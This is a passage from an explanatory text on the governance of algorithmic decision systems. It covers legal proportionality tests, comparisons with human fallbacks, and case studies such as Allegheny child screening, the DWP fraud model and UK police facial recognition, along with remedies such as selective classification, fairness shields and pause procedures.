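A risk matrix covers only the harm from the system. To weigh such harm against the system's purpose, European courts use the proportionality test. The defence to indirect discrimination, that a practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, is one version of it. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Reed set out four steps, which in simplified form are:

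1. **Legitimate aim.** Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. **Suitability.** Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. **Necessity.** Could a less intrusive measure achieve the objective without an unacceptable loss?
4. **Balance.** Do the effects on people's rights outweigh what the measure is likely to contribute to the objective?

Suppose the university wants to keep the scoring system although it marks down applicants from Alexa's university. Its aim of picking capable students from 4,096 applicants in time for the new year is legitimate, though saving money alone would not be enough in a British court. To show that the system is suitable, the university needs evidence that the scores predict who will do well. Keeping the system unchanged is probably not necessary, because staff could read the files from the affected universities,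 or the developers could take the ranking out of the score. The university has to weigh the harm to Alexa and others like her against the value of the scores only if no such option works.

Stopping the system also affects people, so the same steps apply. Preventing more unfair rejections is a legitimate aim. But stopping is suitable only if it prevents them, which it won't if staff use the same university ranking when they read the files. It isn't necessary if restricting the system would be enough. The balance has to include applicants who wait longer for a decision or whom staff wrongly reject.

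The law rarely requires this kind of justification for switching a system off, although *Ricci* shows that cancelling results people already have can be unlawful. Testing both options is still useful, because an operator that tests only one can easily arrive at the answer it prefers. It can make keeping the system look necessary by comparing it only with doing nothing, or make stopping look necessary by comparing it only with carrying on as before. An operator that tests both will often find that each fails at the third step, because a correction or restriction is available.

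If neither is available, the operator has to weigh the severity and pattern of the violations against the harm of stopping the system. In a discrimination case, the operator has to prove its justification once the claimant has shown the disadvantage. An operator with no evidence about its fallback would therefore struggle to argue that stopping would be worse.

### Comparing the system with its fallback

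Suppose a system decides on 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, and wrongly refuses 3 per cent of group A and 5 per cent of group B. If the operator pauses it, staff decide instead and treat both groups alike, but nobody knows how accurate they will be. The table gives two possibilities.

| Who decides | Wrongly refused in A | Wrongly refused in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 240 (3%) | 100 (5%) | 340 |
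| Less accurate staff | 400 (5%) | 100 (5%) | 500 |
| More accurate staff | 280 (3.5%) | 70 (3.5%) | 350 |

With the less accurate staff, a pause closes the gap only by wrongly refusing another 160 people in group A, while group B fares exactly as before. With the more accurate staff, 30 people in group B gain and 40 in group A lose. Whether the operator should pause in that case depends on its ethical view.

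If the aim is to make the fewest errors, the operator should keep the system running in both cases, though with the more accurate staff the difference is only ten people. Pausing is then worthwhile only if staff wrongly refuse fewer than 3.4 per cent of applicants.

**Priority to the worse off.** The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "priority view" to the idea that a benefit matters more the worse off the person is who receives it. Suppose that group B is the worse-off group, and that avoiding a wrongful refusal there counts $w$ times as much as avoiding one in group A. The operator should then pause if the staff's error rate $s$ satisfies

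$$s < \frac{240 + 100w}{8{,}000 + 2{,}000w}$$

With the more accurate staff, this holds if $w$ is above 4/3, but with the less accurate staff it never holds, because nobody in group B gains. The extra weight makes sense if people in group B tend to be poorer or have fewer alternatives, so that a refusal hurts them more. A higher rate of wrongful refusals is not enough to justify it, because that does not by itself make everyone in group B worse off. Unless their circumstances differ, a person wrongly refused in group A loses just as much as one in group B.

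If only the gap between groups counts, the operator should pause the system in both cases, even if staff would wrongly refuse 10 per cent of everyone. On this view, a change that is worse for some people and better for nobody could still be an improvement in one respect, which Parfit called the levelling-down objection. Few egalitarians care only about the gap, but some would reply that people have a complaint when an institution treats their group as less important, whatever the total number of errors. That reply is strong, and largely reflected in law, if the system uses race directly. It is much less convincing if the system makes more errors about group B because it had fewer records to learn from, and the operator is working to fix that.

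So with the less accurate staff, only the strictest egalitarian would pause the system, and the 160 people would have good reason to object. With the more accurate staff, a reasonable operator could either pause the system or keep it running. Leaving group A to the system and having staff decide only group B's cases would cut the total to 310, but it would treat people differently because of their group.

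The comparison requires an estimate of the staff's error rate, which few operators have. They could get one by having staff decide a random sample of files without seeing the scores, then having experts review the refusals. With 1,000 files, an estimate of 3.5 per cent would have a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out 5 per cent but not to distinguish 3.5 per cent from 3.4. The sample should also show whether the staff have a gap of their own, since the table assumes they have none.

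The comparison should also include wrongful approvals and delays. If reviewing a file by hand takes 20 minutes, 10,000 files take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years' work for one person. For an applicant who needs the money this month, a correct decision months later may be no better than a refusal.

### Evidence from child-protection screening

Researchers have measured what the fallback was like for one well-known system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. Staff investigate the highest-scoring reports by default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to.

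Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions before and after the tool arrived, using nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. Most of this gap remained among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, at an estimated 9 to 10.5 points.

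The tool reduced the overall gap by about 3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals from home within three months, a reduction of 1.7 points. The changes were concentrated among the reports with the highest scores. Judged by later removals, needless investigations and missed cases both became less common for Black and white children. A county that paused the tool because of the remaining gap would therefore probably have widened that gap and made more mistakes about both groups.

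These findings call for caution. If the county made other efforts to reduce disparities around 2016, their effects would look like the tool's in a before-and-after comparison. Rittenhouse and colleagues could check for this problem in removals by using reports of abuse, which the county must always investigate, and they got similar results. They could not do the same for the decision to investigate. Removals are also an imperfect measure of danger, since they depend on the judgement of investigators and courts. Finally, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

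Earlier work at Carnegie Mellon University seemed to show that staff judgement improved on the tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points if the county had followed the tool alone. Staff who combined it with their own judgement reduced the gap to 9 points. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some incorrect scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones.

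These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The Carnegie Mellon researchers in 2022 compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, the comparison an operator needs before fully automating the decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with staff working without it, which is the relevant comparison for a pause. Together, the findings suggest that staff using the tool produced a smaller gap than either the staff or the tool would have alone. Even so, a pause today would not restore the screening of 2015, because many of the staff may never have worked without the score.

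Other systems may not compare as well with their fallbacks. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the evidence on this question as limited and mixed. In a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills (2022), giving child-protection workers a risk score reduced both racial disparities and hospital stays for child injuries, although only 4 per cent of the children were Black. In Kentucky, by contrast, Alex Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override a lenient bail recommendation if the defendant was Black, which added to the racial disparity.

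### The UK model that kept running

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had to make this kind of decision about a system that screens requests for advances. An advance is a loan to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. A machine-learning model flags the requests with the highest risk of fraud, and an employee then approves or declines them.

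In February 2024 DWP analysed the model's referrals and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the department concluded that these raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment", mainly because a person always makes the decision. It kept the model running. Caroline Selman, a researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, called the department's approach "hurt first, fix later". The public learned of the analysis only when the charity obtained a redacted copy under freedom of information law.

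DWP's fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), followed in July 2025 and gives two ratios for each group. The first compares how often the model referred the group's requests with how often it referred a comparison group's. The second compares how often the referrals were correct, meaning that an employee then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
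|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For people over 65 the referral ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

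The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and more of those referrals were wrong. Requests from this age group were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to be flagged and then approved. DWP accepted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for people over 45 and promised to retrain it.

The department's test for the other groups was weak because it checked only whether both ratios fell on the same side of 1. Both were below 1 for couples, so the department treated that result as a good outcome. But the model had the same fault with couples as with older claimants: it referred couples almost as often as single people, though its referrals of couples were correct only a quarter as often.

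DWP also stated that nationality is not a protected characteristic, but section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 defines race, which is a protected characteristic, to include nationality.

The department gave four reasons for keeping the model in use. An employee reviews every referral without seeing a risk rating or being told that it came from the model, and some low-risk requests are mixed in. For some groups, the disparities matched the pattern of confirmed fraud. Genuine applicants whom the model flagged typically got their money one day later than others. The model found fraud about three times as effectively as a random check.

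The third reason understates the burden on the people flagged. The one-day figure is a median for approved requests, so it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took or what happened to people wrongly refused. The National Audit Office pointed out in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that older and non-UK claimants were also more likely to have to provide extra evidence. But the blind review is a better safeguard than critics sometimes acknowledge, because employees can't defer to a score they don't see.

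Under the proportionality test, protecting public money is a legitimate aim, and a model that beats random checks is a suitable way to pursue it. But the benefit is small. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. DWP paid out £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. It did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model. Selman said the figures raised questions about whether the model was proportionate.

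DWP's argument is weakest on necessity. In its assessment, the department rejected both doing nothing and demanding full evidence from everyone, and preferred the model to random checks because these find less fraud and burden more genuine applicants. But it did not weigh those drawbacks against the main advantage of random checks, which is that every group would face the same chance of being checked. On the department's figures, checking the same number of requests at random would catch roughly 800 fraudulent requests a year instead of 2,300, lose about £1 million in savings, and put about 1,500 more genuine applicants a year through a check. An operator that wants the fewest errors would reject random checks, but one that cares more about equality might accept them. The choice also changes if the fallback is the older process, in which, according to Trendall, every applicant had to attend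 a face-to-face meeting.

Critics also object that the department could not test for disparities by race or sex, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", as Trendall reports. The committee had concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Missing data should count against keeping a system unchanged, since otherwise an operator could avoid alarms by not collecting data.

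In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, closed its own review without further action. Its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), relies partly on classified information and states that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That is relevant to direct discrimination, but a model can disadvantage foreign nationals without using nationality. The IMA concluded that the citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with a referral ratio of 2.27, unless the ratio for EU citizens is much lower than for other foreign nationals.

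In October 2026 an MP asked DWP how often AI referred claims for investigation, and asked for the results broken down by protected characteristic. DWP gave no figures and replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November DWP was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. DWP's main assurance was again that staff would make all the decisions.

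## Restricting or correcting the system instead of stopping it

Having staff make the final decision, as DWP does, helps with only some faults. The same is true of every partial response, so before choosing one, an operator needs at least a rough idea of what caused the violation.

### Leaving out some uses or cases

The simplest restriction is to stop using the system where it goes wrong. Detroit's police, for example, may run face recognition searches only for suspected violent crimes and home invasions, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. They ran nine searches in a year, all for Black men. A restriction like this exposes fewer people to errors, but it doesn't make the remaining results more accurate, and one group may still bear all the risk.

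If the monitor shows that a system fails one group, it is usually a mistake to exclude that group from the system. If the alternative process is worse or slower, the operator is treating people less favourably because of their group, which for race or sex is direct discrimination. For race, the UK's Equality Act 2010 counts segregation as less favourable treatment, so a separate process could be unlawful however good it is. The separate process may well be worse, and people in the excluded group could wait weeks for an answer that others get in a minute, from staff who make more mistakes. The provider also stops collecting results for that group, which makes the fault harder to repair.

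A restriction can often follow the technical cause instead. Consider the interview software from the first section, which misheard applicants when the sound was poor, especially if their first language was not English. Suppose 1,000 people apply:

| | Clear recording | Poor recording |
|---|---|---|
| English is first language | 760 | 40 |
| Another first language | 150 | 50 |

If the employer sends everyone with another first language to staff, it diverts 200 people, 150 of them needlessly, and misses 40 native speakers with bad microphones. If it sends every poor recording to staff, it diverts 90 people and misses nobody. The second rule still affects 25 per cent of people with another first language and 5 per cent of native speakers, so it could be indirect discrimination if staff are much slower. But the employer can try to justify the rule, and can reduce its effect by letting people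 record again.

In Alexa's case, the rule would list the universities where the score jumps, regardless of their students' race. But some exclusions by group are legitimate. For example, a hospital shouldn't use software on children's scans if nobody has tested it on children.

### Handing uncertain cases to staff

Many systems attach a confidence level to each result. An operator can let the system decide the high-confidence cases and send the rest to staff, an approach researchers call selective classification. This works well if the system's wrong results tend to have low confidence.

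Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested the method on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five, but when models predicted hair colour from photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell for the worst-served group. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy rose for every group, but by different amounts. When the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next worst.

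This can happen with chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model meant to detect fluid can learn to detect tubes instead. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need treatment. Because the model is confident, staff don't review their scans.

To make this precise, let the margin $m$ be the model's confidence if its answer is right, and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. If the operator hands over every case with confidence below $\tau$, then

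$$\text{accuracy on the remaining cases} = \frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}$$

Raising $\tau$ removes both right and wrong answers. Accuracy improves only if it removes a larger share of the wrong ones, and that can be true overall but false for one group. In this invented example, group B is the smaller group and the model relies on a clue that often misleads it about them:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
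|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct among all cases | 700 (87.5%) | 120 (60%) | 820 (82%) |
| Confident cases | 600 | 120 | 720 |
| Correct among confident cases | 570 (95%) | 66 (55%) | 636 (88%) |

Handing over the uncertain cases raises overall accuracy from 82 to 88 per cent but lowers accuracy for group B from 60 to 55 per cent. The handover removes 70 per cent of the errors and 19 per cent of the correct answers in group A, compared with 33 per cent of the errors and 45 per cent of the correct answers in group B.

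These figures leave out what staff do with the cases they receive. If staff get 90 per cent right in both groups, the final number of errors falls from 100 to 50 in group A and from 80 to 62 in group B. Group B is better off than before, but its error rate has gone from about three times group A's to about five times. Whether that counts as progress depends on the ethical views compared in the previous section.

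The best remedy is to improve the model. Jones and colleagues found that handing over uncertain cases helped every group if they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups, which requires group data during training. Later researchers worked on the handover itself. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to train models so that a given level of confidence means the same thing in each group. *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to choose which cases to hand over, with the constraint that no group's accuracy should fall.

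A deployer that can't retrain the model can select cases for human review by the cause of the errors instead of by the model's confidence. The hospital could have a doctor read every scan the model has cleared that shows no tube. It should also check a random sample of confident results from each group, since the handover will never reveal errors in those results.

The operator should also compare handover rates. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confidential Guardian* that a dishonest institution could artificially lower a model's confidence about chosen people while keeping its predictions accurate. The institution could then delay those people's applications indefinitely and justify the delay as caution.

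### Turning decisions into advice

An operator can also keep running the system on every case but let staff make the decisions. This works for errors that staff can see in the file, such as the high score for John, who had a grade point average of 1.8. It helps little if staff have no time to disagree with the system or nothing to check its advice against. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. So a bank can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by describing the score as advice.

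A system's advice can also contaminate the evidence that people use to check it. Detroit's police may not arrest anyone on a face match alone. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. A face search had returned an old photograph of her, and the victim then picked her out of a photo line-up. The victim's choice seemed to confirm the match, but Woodruff was in the line-up only because the software had selected her for her resemblance to the suspect. A 2024 settlement in another case barred Detroit's police from arresting people solely on a line-up that directly follows a face search.

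Staff judge more independently if they record their own decision before they see the score, or never see it, as in DWP's blind review. An operator can measure how well staff catch errors by including some files with deliberately wrong advice. If staff correct only one in ten of these planted errors, turning the system's decisions into advice will probably leave most real errors in place.

### Changing the threshold: the UK police database

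Changing the threshold suits a system that ranks people properly but makes too many errors of one kind. It can't correct a ranking that is wrong. If the university lowers its cut-off because the software underrates applicants like Alexa, more of them will pass, but so will everybody else with a similar score.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise error rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a version of this when they introduced equalised odds. But two people with the same score would then get different results because of their group. Title VII prohibits this for employment tests, and in the UK and the EU it would probably be direct discrimination where the groups are defined by race or sex.

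British police tried a single, higher threshold for facial recognition matches. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns possible matches that score above a threshold. With a higher threshold, it returns fewer wrong suspects but can also miss the right one.

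Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from National Police Chiefs' Council documents that in September 2024 police chiefs learned the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council reversed the order the following month.

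The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports around 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, the higher threshold would cut searches with a possible match from 14,000 a month to 3,500. This drop doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match may be wrong. To judge the restriction, the police needed to know how many correct identifications it prevented and how many innocent people it spared in each group. They could also have kept the higher threshold for most searches and allowed a lower one for cases of murder and missing children, with a second officer checking the results.

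The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's tests. At the setting that police used, the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches for people in the database. But at certain settings, it produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was then in use. Even the data protection regulator had heard about the bias only the week before, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

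With the lower threshold back in place, protection depended on human checks. A trained user and an investigating officer must look at every possible match, and officers must find other evidence before they act. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know this and treated matches as evidence, or made too few further enquiries before acting (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, summarising a Guardian story). The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

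Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, because of possible bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

As a longer-term solution, the Home Office has bought a new algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups, and it planned operational tests for early 2026. The old software dated from 2020, and its maker had released several updates since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Installing one of these updates might have reduced the bias sooner, though it would have needed testing first.

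### Replacing a faulty target or input

Better software won't help if the system accurately predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes this fault in a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated team of nurses. The score predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

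The researchers examined the records of about 50,000 Black and white patients at one hospital. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that the Black share of automatically qualified patients would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent if equally sick patients had equal access to the programme.

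They then trained new models on the same kind of data but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The company that made the score confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent.

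The original score did not use race, so there was no race input to remove. A monitor that compared predicted with actual costs would not have raised an alarm, because the costs reflected unequal care. To find a fault like this, someone has to check whether the prediction target measures what the hospital wants to know.

A new target can have its own bias. Medical records list only the illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed, so a count of chronic illnesses still underestimates how ill people are if they rarely see a doctor. The operator should test the new version against a measure that depends less on access to care, such as examinations of a random sample of patients.

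Changing an input is easier. The university could remove the ranking from its score or correct a wrong entry. But a retrained model may pick up the same information from something else in the file, such as an address. Scoring old files with both versions shows whether Alexa's result changes and who would do worse under the new one.

### Fairness shields

A fairness shield leaves the faulty system alone and changes some of its decisions. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, designed a program that receives each person's group, the system's recommendation and a cost for changing it. The program then keeps or reverses the recommendation. It tries to change as little as possible while guaranteeing that the gap between the groups is within a limit after a fixed number of decisions, $T$:

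$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{total cost of changes}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi \le \kappa \ \text{ after } T \text{ decisions in every possible run}$$

Here $\pi$ is the shield's rule for when to step in, $\varphi$ is the measured gap and $\kappa$ is the limit. The program works backwards from the end. Let $v(s)$ be the lowest expected cost still to come when the counts so far are $s$. After the last decision, $v$ is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite otherwise. Before that,

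$$v(s) = \sum_x \theta(x)\, \min\bigl\{ v(s_{\text{keep}}),\ c + v(s_{\text{change}}) \bigr\}$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the probability that the next case is $x$, and $c$ is the cost of changing its result. For demographic parity, $s$ consists of only four numbers, the applicants and acceptances in each group, so the calculation for 100 decisions took about a second.

Suppose the limit is 10 points and 99 of 100 applicants have received decisions. The university has accepted 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 24 of 49 from group B. The last applicant's group then determines the decision, regardless of their grades. If they are from group B, the shield has to accept them, because rejecting them would leave a gap of 12 points. If they are from group A, it has to reject them, because accepting them would also leave a gap of about 12 points.

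In experiments by Cano and colleagues, models without a shield broke the limits on demographic parity in 44 per cent of cases and those on equal opportunity in 65 per cent, while models with the basic shield never broke them. At a limit of 10 points, enforcing demographic parity usually lowered accuracy by less than 4 per cent, and by nearly 9 per cent at worst. Enforcing equal opportunity lowered it far more, by over 50 per cent on data about German borrowers. One likely reason is that the shield has to act before it is known who merits the favourable result, yet guarantee that the limit holds whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

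In these tests every change carried the same penalty, so the shield minimised the number of changes and did not favour borderline cases over clear ones. The researchers suggest a higher penalty for changing decisions that the system is confident about, but that would also make the shield less likely to change decisions that are confident but wrong, like those about the chest X-rays.

Keeping the gap small in each period doesn't guarantee a small gap overall. Suppose a university accepts one applicant in ten from each group in a year when 10 people from group A and 90 from group B apply. The next year it accepts nine in ten from each group, but 90 people from group A and 10 from group B apply. The gap is zero in each year, yet over both years the university has accepted 82 per cent of applicants from group A and 18 per cent from group B.

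A shield can compensate for a disparity in earlier periods, but the benefit goes to later applicants, not to the people the system wrongly rejected. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the system accepts 50 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B over the first 1,000 decisions. The shield could then let group B's rate rise to 72 per cent over the next 1,000, while group A's stays at 50.

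Closing an old gap quickly also takes drastic changes. Cano and colleagues note in their work on coin tosses that the $t$-th decision can move a running average by at most $1/t$. If the system has accepted 350 of 1,000 people from group B, a shield would have to accept the next 182 to bring the rate up to 45 per cent. An operator that installs a shield after an alarm should therefore restart the count and reopen the old decisions separately.

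A newer design, described in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026), acts more gently. It reverses decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the running result moves away from its target. In one version the probability is four times the squared distance, so it is 4 per cent at a distance of 10 points and 16 per cent at 20. The table gives averages for 500 people over 18 combinations of data and model, with a limit of 15 points. "Fixed" repeats the same basic shield in each period, and "adaptive" recalculates it to account for past decisions.

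| Shield | Final gap | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Fixed | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Adaptive | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

The adaptive shield met the limit with far fewer changes. The energy shield also aimed for a stricter long-run limit of 7.5 points, and it changed about 19 more decisions per 500 people.

The main objection to all these shields is that they treat individuals differently to balance group totals. Two people with identical files can get different results because of their group and the order in which they applied. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency's written test had passed 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white ones. The agency then promoted about 23 per cent of all its Black candidates and 14 per cent of its white ones. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this overall result was no defence against the claims of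 Black candidates whom the test had excluded, because Title VII protects individuals.

A shield that reverses a hiring decision because of someone's race would probably be unlawful in the United States, the UK and the EU. Shields are easier to defend in online advertising, where which advertisement someone sees usually matters little to that person. The operator should still record the changes the shield makes. Otherwise, a good group result may hide that the model is getting worse and the shield is correcting it more often.

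### When a restriction is enough

A restriction is enough only if the operator can recognise the affected cases before the system does harm. The rule for poor recordings works because the employer can measure sound quality before anyone reads the rating. If the operator doesn't know the cause, it can look for a pattern in the alarms. It should then test the resulting rule on other cases, because a rule based on three alarms may fit only those three people. The worse the harm, the more of the errors the rule must catch. Missing one in twenty might be tolerable when deciding whom to invite to a first interview, but not when deciding whether to remove a child from their family.

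The operator has to check that, for each group, the system does at least as well on the cases it still decides as the fallback would. The operator needs enough decisions to make that comparison, and a month without an alarm may be very weak evidence.

Staff also need time to handle the cases they receive. They can probably manage the 90 poor recordings, but a restriction that covers most cases gives them nearly as much work as a pause, so the operator may as well stop the system while looking for the fault.

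The operator should decide in advance what loss of performance it will accept and what results would lead it to lift or tighten the restriction. Raising the threshold reduced the bias, but the police chiefs reversed the change within about a month because of a loss of performance that they could have estimated beforehand by running old searches at the higher threshold.

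## Pausing a system and deciding when to restart it

Sometimes an operator can't restrict a system safely, because nobody knows the cause of the fault yet or because the fault could turn up anywhere. The operator then has to either keep running a system it distrusts or pause it while someone investigates. The investigation may clear the system.

### Why a pause needs less proof than withdrawal

Courts face a similar problem when someone asks for an order before the trial. In *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), the House of Lords held that claimants must show there is a serious question to be tried, but not that they will probably win. The court then considers which side would suffer more from a mistaken order, giving particular weight to harm that money can't repair.

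The earlier formula for alarm limits leads to the same conclusion. In that example, stopping the system needlessly was as bad as 1,000 wrongful rejections, which put the limit for the sceptic's wealth at 100. If the stop is a pause that ends after two months, a needless one might be only as bad as 200 wrongful rejections, and the limit drops to 20. The unfair system would then typically reach the limit after 300 pairs of decisions instead of 460, with 16 fewer wrongful rejections. But a fair system now has up to a 5 per cent chance of a needless pause, compared with 1 per cent before.

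Requiring less evidence to pause a system than to withdraw it makes sense only if the pause ends. A pause that lasts for years has about the same drawbacks as withdrawal, but the operator ordered it on much weaker evidence.

### What a pause order has to settle

It should be easier to start a pause than to end one. An overseer like Unica could be allowed to stop the scoring for two days on her own, after which a manager confirms or lifts the pause in writing. Applicants are then protected before she has to convince anyone senior, and a mistaken pause lasts only two days. A provider may also be able to switch the system off for all its customers at once. That protects more people, but every customer then needs a fallback on the same day.

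On the day the pause starts, the university will have applications at every stage. Those without a score go to the fallback. If an application has a score but no decision, staff should decide without looking at the score. The university should hold back any rejections it hasn't sent until someone has read the files. It can usually send offers, unless places are so scarce that an applicant with an inflated score would take one from somebody else. Stopping new scores doesn't undo the effects of old ones. If a flag from a benefits system has already frozen someone's payments, the agency has to review that freeze separately.

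The fallback's capacity limits how long the pause can last. Suppose an agency gets 500 applications a week and its staff can decide 300 by hand. After six weeks, 1,200 people are waiting, and a new applicant will wait four weeks before anyone opens her file. If applicants can't reasonably wait longer than that, the agency has six weeks to finish its investigation or find more staff. Taking urgent cases first helps the people who need money now, but everyone else waits longer. The group monitor should keep running on the staff's decisions, since they may also show a gap between groups.

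Investigators need the system as it was when the monitor flagged the violation. The operator should therefore keep the exact model version in a copy that the provider can't update, along with the thresholds, the files as the system received them, the scores, what staff saw and decided, and the monitor's settings. The operator may have to suspend routine deletion of some of these records, as far as data protection law allows.

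A pause order needs a review date and a rule for what happens if nobody has decided by then. Keeping the system off by default gives people who want it back a reason to get the investigation finished, whereas restarting it by default lets them gain from delay. Setting a later date on which the pause becomes a withdrawal prevents the pause from continuing indefinitely.

### Automatic triggers and overseers' judgement

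An operator can fix a trigger in advance, such as pausing whenever the sceptic's wealth reaches 20, or it can leave the decision to an overseer. Fixed triggers are much better at catching small, steady gaps. Suppose an overseer handles 20 applicants from each group per week in the system with approval rates of 60 and 50 per cent. On average she sees 12 approvals in group A and 10 in group B. By chance, group B will have at least as many approvals as group A in nearly a third of weeks, so even an attentive overseer could easily miss the gap.

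In experiments, people have also gone along with much cruder bias. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates in 1,526 simulated hiring scenarios. With no AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the advice was poor.

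In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) tested 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. These professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

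Neither experiment tested how people respond to a monitor's alarm, so overseers like Unica, who gets an explicit warning and a counterpart to compare, may do better. The child-protection staff in Allegheny County were also less likely to follow incorrect scores than correct ones. They had other information about each family, which can help people recognise a score that doesn't fit the case but doesn't help them recognise a gap between groups.

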